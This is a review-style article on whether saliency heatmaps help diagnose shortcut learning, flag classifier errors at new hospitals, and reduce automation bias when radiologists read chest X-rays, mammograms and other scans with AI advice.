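*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found that training a network to look inside the lungs often did not improve both its heatmaps and its accuracy. The paper started from the assumption that this training should improve both when a network fails at a new hospital because it looks outside the lungs.

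Researchers built two chest X-ray tasks, each with a known shortcut. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two hospitals. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had X-rays taken from the same direction, either front to back or back to front. The researchers reversed both links in the test images, so a network that relied on the shortcut would do badly.

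The team tried five remedies, each of which used a marked region that was supposed to contain the relevant anatomy. For the heart task, this was simply a large circle that left out the image's edges. For pneumonia, it was the radiologists' boxes. The table gives the results of ordinary training and three of the remedies, with IoU measured between the marked region and the brightest part of an integrated gradients map:

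| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

GradMask penalises the network for large gradients outside the region. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises the network if its internal activations change.

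On the heart task, ActDiff raised the IoU from 0.33 to 0.58, but the AUROC rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. Ordinary training on data without the hospital link gave an AUROC of 0.93, so ActDiff recovered little of the lost performance despite its much better map. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02, so a reviewer who chose between the two networks by their heatmaps would have picked the one with the lower AUROC.

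One explanation from Viviano and colleagues is that the shortcut also exists inside the marked region. Hospitals differ in how they process images as well as in how they position patients' shoulders, and hiding the shoulders does not remove the processing differences. The pneumonia result is weaker evidence than the heart result because its IoU values are all close to zero, so a relationship would be hard to detect. The team also used small datasets with very strong shortcuts.

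Heatmaps and performance did improve together, as expected, in an artificial task where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in a bottom corner. This fits the earlier examples, since the box was separate from everything the network was supposed to use.

### The inset in endoscopy pictures

An October 2026 benchmark, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026), uses a shortcut that was already in the data. It tests three networks trained on Kvasir, a public collection of 4,000 endoscopy images in eight classes. Some images include a small green picture from ScopeGuide, a system that shows the endoscope's position in the body. This inset appears in 96.6% of the images of a normal caecum (the start of the large bowel) and in none of the images from the upper digestive tract. A network that detects the inset can therefore rule out the three upper-tract classes.

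Asare and colleagues blacked out the inset in the 149 test images that had one. They also measured what share of each heatmap's total brightness fell on the inset, using 40 of these images and two of the three networks. A ratio of 1 means this share equals the inset's share of the image's area.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM ratio | SHAP ratio | LIME ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
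| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 95.3% | 94.0% | 1.19 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 93.3% | 89.3% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| MobileViT-S (small transformer) | 96.6% | 87.2% | – | – | – |

The inset received more than its expected share of ResNet50's heatmaps, and in one image of a caecum the Grad-CAM map concentrated on it. Yet ResNet50 lost the least accuracy when the inset was blacked out. The larger transformer lost more, although the inset received less than its expected share of that network's Grad-CAM and SHAP maps. Asare and colleagues conclude that blacking out the inset showed which network depended on it, while the heatmaps did not.

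That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. MobileViT-S was the only network with a statistically significant loss, and the study did not measure its heatmaps on the inset. The 4-point loss for ViT-B/16 could be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the study does not show that ViT-B/16 depended on the inset more than ResNet50 did.

The two measurements also capture different things. ResNet50 may use the inset but have enough other evidence to reach the same diagnosis without it. Covering the inset could then lower the network's score without changing the predicted class, so accuracy would stay the same. A black square is also an imperfect way to remove the cue. Rong and colleagues found that the shape of a deleted region can reveal the class, and a black square in the usual corner could still indicate that an inset had been there. The test may therefore understate how much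 the networks relied on the inset.

### Auditing a model and trusting one map

Most of the successes above came from people who looked for a pattern across many images and then checked it. The number of heatmaps a reviewer needs depends on how common the shortcut is. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, ten randomly chosen heatmaps will include at least one tagged photograph 89% of the time. If a marker appears in only 1% of X-rays, a reviewer needs about 300 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one with the marker, and must then notice it.

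Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to reduce this work. A program computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones together. The reviewer can estimate how many groups to examine from the eigenvalues, a list of numbers that the grouping method produces. If the maps form four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse images, the four groups were a horse with its rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

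SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by eye. Their neural network accepted only square pictures, so the program had added padding at the borders. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue because of the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is the clearest case of heatmaps exposing an unsuspected shortcut, though SpRAy needed a whole collection of heatmaps to find it.

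The method can't reveal a shortcut that the heatmaps it groups don't show. It put tags on upright and wide photographs into separate groups, which suggests that it works best when a shortcut stays in one place. A marker that a technician puts somewhere different on each X-ray might not form a group, and changing backgrounds in camera footage raise a similar problem. Developers can also check the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool that summarises a large X-ray collection and picks out images for people to review.

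A radiologist cannot tell for certain from one patient's heatmap whether the classifier relies on a shortcut. A heatmap that highlights the lungs does not rule one out, because the classifier could be using contrast, sex or scanner texture while the map looks normal. A highlighted hospital marker is a stronger reason for doubt, but it may be a false alarm, as it was for the networks without shortcuts that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Changing the marker and running the classifier again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for watermarks, would be a more direct check.

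## A move to a new hospital: can heatmaps flag wrong diagnoses?

A classifier that has passed an audit for shortcuts still makes mistakes, and often makes more at a hospital that contributed no training data. Staff there cannot know in advance which diagnoses are wrong. One argument for heatmaps is that a bright area in the wrong place warns the reader to distrust the diagnosis.

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, reports that when either of two networks misclassified a brain MRI scan, its heatmap tended to scatter across the image or shift away from the tumour. But Sharma gives no numbers to support this, and all eight heatmaps in the paper come from confident, correct predictions.

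In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection of chest X-rays. They tested both networks on 21,834 X-rays from other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The Stanford and Hanoi labels record the consensus of three or five radiologists, while the NIH labels come from a program that searched written reports.

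Each pairing of an X-ray with one possible finding counts as a decision. With 12 findings at the NIH and Hanoi and eight at Stanford, each network made 303,768 decisions. A decision that a finding is present is a flag. Before the analysis, the researchers fixed three hypotheses:

1. For the same finding, heatmaps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital than at the NIH.
2. Heatmaps for wrong flags are less concentrated on the chest than heatmaps for correct flags.
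3. At a new hospital, adding this concentration to the network's own confidence detects errors better than confidence does alone.

Their measure of concentration is anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest fills)

Enrichment is the share of the heatmap's brightness that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest fills. If 80% of the brightness falls inside a chest that fills half the image, enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. An even heatmap scores 1. The division corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Without it, an even heatmap would score 0.5 when the chest fills half the image and 0.7 when it fills 70%, although the network is no better in the second case.

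A program outlined the lungs and heart, and the researchers widened the outline slightly to include the edges where fluid collects. The widened outline contained, on average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as a finding. This standard is lenient because a heatmap on the wrong lung can score as high as one on the correct lung.

### Scoring an error detector

So far, AUROC has measured how well a network separates sick patients from healthy ones. Chapagai and colleagues also use it to measure how well a score separates correct decisions from wrong ones. For flags, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong flag.

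For example, suppose three correct flags have enrichments of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4, and two wrong flags have 1.65 and 1.5. Pairing each correct flag with each wrong one gives six pairs. 1.7 is higher than both wrong flags' values, 1.6 is higher than one of them, and 1.4 is higher than neither. The AUROC is 3/6 = 0.5, so enrichment is no better than guessing here, even though the highest value belongs to a correct flag.

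The competing score is the network's confidence, which the researchers measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for that finding, on a log-odds scale. With a threshold probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and an output of 50% (odds of 1 to 1), the distance is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. They also ran each network on a mirror image of the X-ray and recorded how closely the two outputs agreed.

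Confidence is a simple baseline for detecting errors, and it is hard to beat. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared a network's output probability with eight more elaborate scores on six medical datasets, and none of the eight was consistently better. They also point out that only the order of the scores matters for detecting errors. An overconfident network's scores can therefore flag errors as well as a well-calibrated network's, if they rank the decisions in the same order.

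### Rankings that transferred and thresholds that did not

Both networks could still rank patients at the new sites. On the findings that the NIH and Stanford data share, DenseNet-121's AUROC for disease fell from 0.857 to 0.824. On the findings that the NIH and Hanoi data share, its AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, possibly because the Hanoi labels are cleaner.

Chapagai and colleagues tuned the thresholds on NIH images, where DenseNet-121 detected 42% of oedema cases. At Stanford it detected only one of 121 cases (0.8%), and the transformer detected none. Yet both networks still ranked images with oedema above those without it reasonably well there, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76. Across the three sites, between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, so there were many errors for an error detector to find.

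The heatmaps located findings much less accurately than radiologists did. Saporta and colleagues' outlines and radiologist benchmark cover 520 of the Stanford findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate on these findings was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

The first hypothesis held for DenseNet-121 when the researchers analyzed each finding separately. Heatmaps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. With all findings pooled, the change disappeared because the sites had different mixes of findings. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others, and its pooled enrichment at Stanford rose.

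A hospital could use such shifts in the heatmaps as a sign that its images differ from the training data, but they don't reliably show whether the diagnoses have become worse. In Hanoi, some of DenseNet-121's heatmaps became less concentrated even though the model ranked patients better.

### Adding heatmaps to confidence

To test the third hypothesis, the researchers fitted two error detectors on half of the NIH test patients. One combined confidence with mirror-image agreement, and the other added enrichment. They then applied both detectors to the remaining NIH patients and the new hospitals. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct flags from wrong ones:

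| Network and site | Wrong flags | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Detector without enrichment | Detector with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 65% | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 49% | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
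| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 63% | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment alone was close to chance in every case except DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there confidence did better. The second hypothesis therefore clearly held in one of six cases. It also technically held for the transformer at the NIH, where the confidence interval (0.509 to 0.539) lies just above 0.5, but an advantage that small has no practical value.

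The third hypothesis failed. Adding enrichment never significantly raised the AUROC for flags. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site for either network, so any benefit the test missed must be tiny. A gain of 0.011 would put about one more pair in a hundred in the right order.

The choice of heatmap method doesn't seem to explain the result. Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test on both networks, so its heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned. But it worked poorly on the transformer, where its heatmaps were nearly even, so Chapagai and colleagues relied on LIME and SHAP for that network. LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other, and their AUROCs for detecting wrong flags stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. The researchers did not try methods designed for transformers, such as AttnLRP, which might do better.

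### The reversal in Hanoi

For DenseNet-121, adding enrichment in Hanoi made error detection significantly worse, with the AUROC falling from 0.669 to 0.646. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence and mirror-image agreement, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a mild warning sign. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated heatmaps were more often right, so the detector adjusted for concentration in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP showed the same reversal between the two sites.

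"Reversal" slightly overstates this, because the NIH relationship was so weak. Enrichment's AUROC there was 0.484, with a confidence interval that just includes 0.5. Mirror-image agreement also transferred badly. In Hanoi, confidence alone (0.685) did better than the detector that combined it with agreement (0.669). Any extra signal can cause this problem if developers calibrate it at one hospital and use it at another.

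Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. For example, two hospitals might each have 100 flags for finding A and 100 for finding B. If heatmaps for A always have an enrichment of 1.9 and those for B always 1.4, enrichment can't distinguish correct flags from wrong ones within either finding. At the first hospital, 30 of the A flags and 70 of the B flags are correct, and the pooled AUROC of enrichment is 0.30. At the second, 70 of the A flags and 30 of the B flags are correct, so the relationship reverses and the AUROC is 0.70, even though the enrichment for each finding is the same at both hospitals.

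In Hanoi, for example, DenseNet-121 raised 195 flags for infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), and their heatmaps had a low median enrichment of 1.33. Only 58 of the Hanoi X-rays had infiltration, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong, compared with 57% of all flags. When all findings are pooled, this alone would make low enrichment look like a sign of error. When the researchers analysed each finding separately, enrichment's median AUROC for DenseNet-121 was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

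A difference in labelling between the sites may also have contributed. The program that labelled the NIH images made mistakes, so some "wrong" flags are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their heatmaps would look sensible. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) compared positive labels in this collection with an expert's reading of the images, but it could not estimate how often the labels missed a finding, which is the error that matters here.

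The direction of the X-rays also differed. All the Hanoi images were taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test images were taken from front to back. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes direction as a well-documented source of differences between collections, so it compares only back-to-front images from its four collections.

### Why a wrong diagnosis can have a plausible heatmap

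In DenseNet-121, the values in the class activation map add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so a high score for a tumour, even a wrong one, requires a bright area somewhere on the map. If the network has misclassified a harmless scar in the lung as a tumour, the bright area will be on the scar. A tumour could also appear in the lung, so the heatmap looks reasonable even though the diagnosis is wrong.

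The enrichment values fit this explanation. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at every site, and fewer than 3% of its flags scored below the even level of 1. A check for heatmaps that point outside the chest would therefore catch almost nothing. Among flags, enrichment was nearly unrelated to confidence, so it added new information, but that information had little to do with whether the diagnosis was right.

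A stricter measure than enrichment might do better. A radiologist can see when a heatmap for an enlarged heart highlights the top of a lung, but enrichment does not register that error. Chapagai and colleagues tested only enrichment and suggest that other measures, such as disagreement between heatmap methods, might behave differently.

Two studies that compared heatmaps with marked abnormalities give some reason to doubt that heatmaps can flag wrong diagnoses. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined integrated gradients maps for three networks on the Hanoi collection. When a network misidentified an abnormality, more of the map's brightness still fell inside the radiologists' boxes than would be expected by chance. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap with a radiologist's box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.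 They used only one collection, so their study did not involve a move between hospitals.

Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, found something similar in microscope slides. Their classifier gives every patch of a slide an attention weight, which can serve as a heatmap. The weights ranked patches inside the lesion above the rest of the slide with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84, and did so equally well whether the classifier got the slide right or wrong. When the researchers gave the classifier only the patches from the lesion, it became better at telling benign from atypical tissue but no better at three finer distinctions, where its main difficulty was classifying the lesion rather than finding it.

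These results are about images that contain a real abnormality. Viviano and colleagues found that whole networks with better-placed heatmaps were not reliably more accurate, and these results extend that finding to individual diagnoses.

### What confidence and new thresholds can do

Confidence was the most reliable warning sign of a wrong diagnosis in Chapagai and colleagues' study, but its AUROC for flags was only 0.61 to 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of wrong ones by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network and site.

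For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50%, and at the NIH the enrichment rule raised it slightly, from 64% to 65%. But the confidence rule would have set aside about 168 of the 504 correct flags in Hanoi, or a third. A hospital could send the less confident half to a radiologist first, but it could not safely discard those flags.

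Confidence can work better within a single collection of images. Sharma's networks classified about 96% of brain scans correctly, and setting aside the least certain 5% raised accuracy on the rest to 98%, which removed roughly half of the errors. However, the training and test images came from the same public collection and may have included the same patients, so results at a new hospital would probably be worse. Confidence also can't reveal what *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) calls silent failures, which are wrong answers that look as confident as correct ones.

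A lower threshold is a simpler remedy for the collapse in oedema detection at Stanford. The networks still ranked oedema cases above most others, so lowering the threshold would have caught many more of them, but with more false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that each hospital retune the thresholds on a local sample before using a classifier, although they did not measure how much this would help.

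Hernandez and colleagues saw a threshold fail in the opposite direction. Their threshold was meant to clear benign slides, and it correctly cleared about half of them in the original collection. At a second hospital it cleared between 0% and 7%, so pathologists would have had to review nearly every benign slide.

Heatmaps helped flag missed findings under one condition. DenseNet-121's heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest when it had missed a finding than when it had correctly reported none. This makes sense if, in many misses, the network responded to real evidence in the chest but its score stayed just below the threshold. Confidence already picks up most of these near misses because their scores are close to the threshold, so enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by less than 0.01 with the detectors fitted at the NIH.

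When the researchers refitted the detectors with labels from each new hospital, the gains rose to 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and to 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Refitting did not improve the detection of wrong flags for either network at any site. The researchers added this analysis after the planned tests, so its results need confirmation. Refitting also requires X-rays that local radiologists have already labelled, and Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use them to retune its thresholds and confidence scores. A lower threshold would turn many near misses into flags, with no need for a heatmap.

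In this study, knowing how much of a heatmap lies inside the chest gave a program almost no help in flagging wrong diagnoses. No radiologists read the heatmaps. A person who looks at the X-ray and the overlay together has more information, but could also be misled by them.

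## Radiologists reading with heatmaps

Whether a heatmap shown beside the scan helps a radiologist depends on how people respond to advice from a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Supporters of heatmaps hope that seeing what drove the advice will make radiologists more critical of it.

Studies of radiologists reading with heatmaps measure accuracy (how often the readers are right), confidence (how sure they say they are) and trust (how willing they are to rely on the AI). A heatmap can raise confidence and trust without improving accuracy.

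### Mammograms with false advice

The most favourable result comes from a breast imaging study published in 2026, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammography examinations three times, with at least a month between sessions. They read them first alone, then with an AI's advice, and then with the advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

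The AI's advice was a category on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard for reporting mammograms. The scale runs from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very probably cancer), and a move from 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan. The researchers secretly shifted the AI's category by one step in 30% of the examinations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the change was large enough to be plausible but too small to be obviously wrong.

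For some altered examinations, the readers saw the advice before deciding. For others, they gave their own reading first and could then revise it. The study's term for an unjustified revision is anchoring bias.

| Response to false advice | AI advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice that came first (automation bias) | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct reading to match the advice (anchoring bias) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

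Both rates fell by about half, but the effect looks smaller in the researchers' statistical model. The adjusted odds ratio for automation bias was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), compared with about 0.38 from the raw counts. Applied to the starting rate of 36.1%, an odds ratio of 0.56 would lower it to roughly 24%, rather than the observed 17.8%. That is still a worthwhile reduction, but of about a third rather than half.

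The least experienced readers followed the false advice most often, but they also improved most with heatmaps, from 41.7% of cases to 20.0%. The most experienced readers went from 30.0% to about one in six. Each experience group had only two people, so these differences may reflect the individuals as much as their experience.

On the examinations with unaltered advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% when the radiologists read alone to 90.1% when they had the advice and the heatmaps. Because this comparison includes the benefit of the advice itself, it cannot show whether the heatmaps helped readers tell good advice from bad or just made them more sceptical of all advice. Either effect would lower the rate of automation bias.

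### Practice, and maps that may have contradicted the advice

The study was "fully crossed", meaning that every reader read every examination under every condition, but the order was fixed and the heatmap session came last. By then the radiologists had seen the same mammograms twice and had spent a session with an AI that was off by a category in nearly a third of them. A month's gap makes a particular image harder to remember, but a reader could easily remember that the AI was unreliable. Some of the improvement might therefore have appeared in a third session without heatmaps.

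*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* has the same weakness. Three radiologists assessed 912 images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter, but people tend to be faster on a second reading anyway. The heatmaps also matched the radiologists' outlines of the tumours unusually well, with an average IoU of 0.72, so they pointed readers to the tumours, which the coarser maps on chest X-rays could not do.

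Another problem with the mammography study is that the researchers created the false advice by changing the AI's recommendation, not the network behind it, so the heatmaps most likely still explained the original recommendation. If the network correctly puts a suspicious lump in category 4 and the researchers change this to 3, the heatmap still highlights the lump. This draws the reader's attention to the evidence for category 4, and the reader may well choose 4 despite the false advice.

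A network that misjudged the lump on its own would produce a different map. The bright area might lie on healthy tissue elsewhere, or on the lump but for the wrong reason. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps for genuine errors on chest X-rays were about as well placed on the chest as those for correct diagnoses. Heatmaps that reveal an experimenter's alteration may therefore help much less in catching a network's own mistakes.

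Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All the readers came from one centre, half of the examinations showed cancer, and an AI in clinical use would be wrong far less than 30% of the time. They regard the study as a controlled demonstration that bias exists and that its rate can change, not as an estimate of how common it is in screening. They also suggest that some bias remained because radiologists may misread the heatmaps, give too much weight to the AI's apparent confidence, or rely on mental shortcuts when short of time.

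Their lead researcher, Pesapane, has since made a cautious case for heatmaps in the column *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, which says that a saliency map "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The column advises radiologists to treat a heatmap as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance.

### A randomised comparison on the same task

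An earlier mammography study avoided the problem of practice by giving heatmaps to only some of the radiologists. For *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists, who each gave a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 examinations. In the first of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, or with both a heatmap and a list of case attributes such as the shape and margin of a mass.

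Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Half of the errors made the breast look healthier than it was and half made it look worse. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions whether they were right or wrong, and the explanations had little effect on this.

A senior radiologist, not a network, drew these heatmaps over the area most likely to be diseased, using red for a high probability of cancer, yellow for a low one and green for none. They were probably better placed than heatmaps from a network, and the researchers did not derive them from the false suggestions. If an independent heatmap were enough to keep a false category from misleading readers, these should have done so.

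One reason it did not may be that a heatmap mostly shows where a lump is, not how suspicious it is. A radiologist who has already found the lump learns almost nothing from the heatmap about whether the lump belongs in category 3 or 4.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Only some of the 92 radiologists took part in the comparison of explanations, and each saw just eight wrong suggestions. Readers also had to click a button to see the heatmap, whereas Pesapane and colleagues showed it with the advice. But this experiment is the fairer test of the two, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the heatmap group had more practice.

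Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could make matters worse. Busy readers may use it selectively to justify what they already intended to decide. Its technical appearance may also make the advice look sound, so readers accept it without checking.

Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. With the study, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) published a picture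 showing that the readers' screen offered a heatmap. Every group had this option, so the experiment cannot show whether the heatmap helped, only that having one available did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

### A model with a built-in bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, came closer to testing heatmaps on a network's own mistakes. They gave 457 hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

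The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without heatmaps. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older and one that predicted heart failure for patients with a high body mass index. In principle, clinicians could notice such a bias when the heatmap marked something other than the heart or lungs.

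Without any AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did much more harm than the ordinary model did good. Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but this recovery was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased, so many may not have realised what an oddly placed bright area could mean.

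The confidence interval includes a gain of about 5.7 points, which would recover half of the 11.3 points lost. The study therefore does not rule out that heatmaps help against a biased model, even by proportionally as much as Pesapane and colleagues reported. However, clinicians who had heatmaps still did significantly worse with a biased model than with no AI at all.

### A detector built to fail

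A detector that finds almost nothing should do great harm to diagnosis if radiologists believe whatever a machine marks. Chinese researchers built one as a placebo for clinical trials on intracranial aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. According to the trial protocol *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, they trained a real detector and a sham one on the same 16,422 CT scans of blood vessels. In a separate set of 1,810 cases, the real detector flagged 93% of the patients with aneurysms and the sham flagged 2%. Their false alarm rates were about the same (specificities of 0.79 and 0.80), so a radiologist could not recognise the sham by how often it marked something.

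Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported the reader study in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection at CT Angiography*. Twenty-eight radiologists each read scans from 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms, giving 1,400 chances to find an aneurysm. On their own, the radiologists succeeded 823 times (59%). After seeing the sham AI's output, they dropped 44 of these correct diagnoses and added seven, leaving 786 (56%).

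On this task, the sham's bad marks therefore did little harm compared with no AI, but readers' sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points higher with the real detector than with the sham.

The result from Shi and colleagues is good news about radiologists, but it offers little evidence about heatmaps as explanations. A mark on a suspected aneurysm is the detector's answer rather than an explanation of it, and the radiologist can check it by looking at the artery. The study also did not compare the same advice with and without a heatmap.

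The results probably also depended on the radiologists having first made a diagnosis alone. The figures count changes to that diagnosis, and someone who has already seen an aneurysm has good reason to keep that finding when the AI doesn't mark it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, nine readers looked at the AI's marks before the scans, after five sample cases in which the marks were correct. False marks made them significantly more suspicious of an aneurysm.

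However, reading the images first without AI does not always protect radiologists from wrong advice. In the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists abandoned correct initial readings almost as often as they followed wrong advice shown before they had made a reading. Radiologists may find it easier to move a borderline lump by one category than to withdraw an aneurysm they have already identified.

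### Where the marks lead the eye

Eye-tracking gives some idea of how an AI's marks affect readers. A July 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, recorded where readers looked on mammograms. The AI outlined suspicious regions and scored each one. When it failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They looked at these cases less often and for less time, so the missing mark seems to have led them to stop searching sooner.

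Heatmaps could affect readers differently from these outlines, for better or worse. An AI that detects nothing can leave a mammogram unmarked, but a rescaled heatmap normally has a brightest area even when the score is low. That area might keep the reader searching, but it might also draw their attention to the wrong place or make healthy tissue look suspicious.

A study of eye disease provides some evidence for that last danger. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, either unaided, with an AI's grades, or with its grades and an integrated gradients heatmap. With heatmaps, they became more accurate on patients who had the disease but less accurate on patients who did not. In a screening programme,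 where most patients are healthy, even a small loss of accuracy on healthy patients could outweigh the gain. Half of the examinations in the study by Pesapane and colleagues showed cancer, so its overall accuracy would tend to hide such a loss.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the source of the error, but that alone does not explain their conflicting results. Heatmaps that contradict a false recommendation could explain why Pesapane and colleagues found a benefit and Jabbour and colleagues found no clear one. But the heatmaps in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues were also independent of the false advice, and they made little difference.

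The readers' expertise could matter more. A breast radiologist can judge the highlighted tissue, but many of the hospital clinicians in the respiratory failure study do not interpret X-rays for a living and may not have known whether a bright area was in a sensible place. Good advice also helps non-specialists more. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the readings of internal medicine and emergency doctors, but only slightly improved those of radiologists. The readers who benefit most from a heatmap when the diagnosis is correct may therefore have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

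The studies also used different measures, as Pesapane and colleagues counted how often readers followed false advice, while Jabbour and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy. Following false advice is not always automation bias, since a reader might have chosen the same wrong category without the advice. When the six breast radiologists read without advice, they were wrong on about 14% of the examinations for which the study left the advice unaltered. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for part of the 17.8% that remained with heatmaps. A measure of accuracy would include such mistakes in the baseline too.

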